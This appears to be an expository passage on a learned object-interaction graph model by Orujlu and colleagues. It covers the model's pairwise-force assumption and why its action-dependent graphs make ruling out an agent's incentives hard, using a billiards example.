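Orujlu and colleagues' model has a node for each object and a node for each force between objects. At every step, one learned component selects which objects interact, and another selects which objects the resulting force affects. If one ball hits another, arrows run from both balls to a force and from the force to both balls at the next step. A third ball that nothing touches gets an arrow only from its own past. The model learns from images, and reinforcement learning trains the components that select the arrows.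 They report that it predicts physical interactions better than models with dense connections, especially over longer periods and when the number of objects varies.

To keep the learning manageable, they assume that every force acts between exactly two objects and affects no others. This works for collisions between balls, but one post may affect thousands of users, who then affect each other. The learned components can also leave out a real interaction, which has the same effect as a missing arrow in a hand-drawn diagram.

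The model predicts what will happen after an action, but it has no utility nodes, so it can't show an incentive on its own. Adding a utility node wouldn't be enough, because the arrows depend on what has happened so far, including the agent's own actions. Suppose a player earns a point if the third ball drops into a pocket, and the current shot misses that ball. The graph for this shot has no path from the shot to the third ball, but a slightly different shot would have hit the ball and created one.

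To rule out an incentive, an analyst would have to combine the graphs for every action the agent could take. For billiards, the combined graph would connect nearly every pair of balls, so it would be almost as dense as the fixed diagram the method was meant to avoid.
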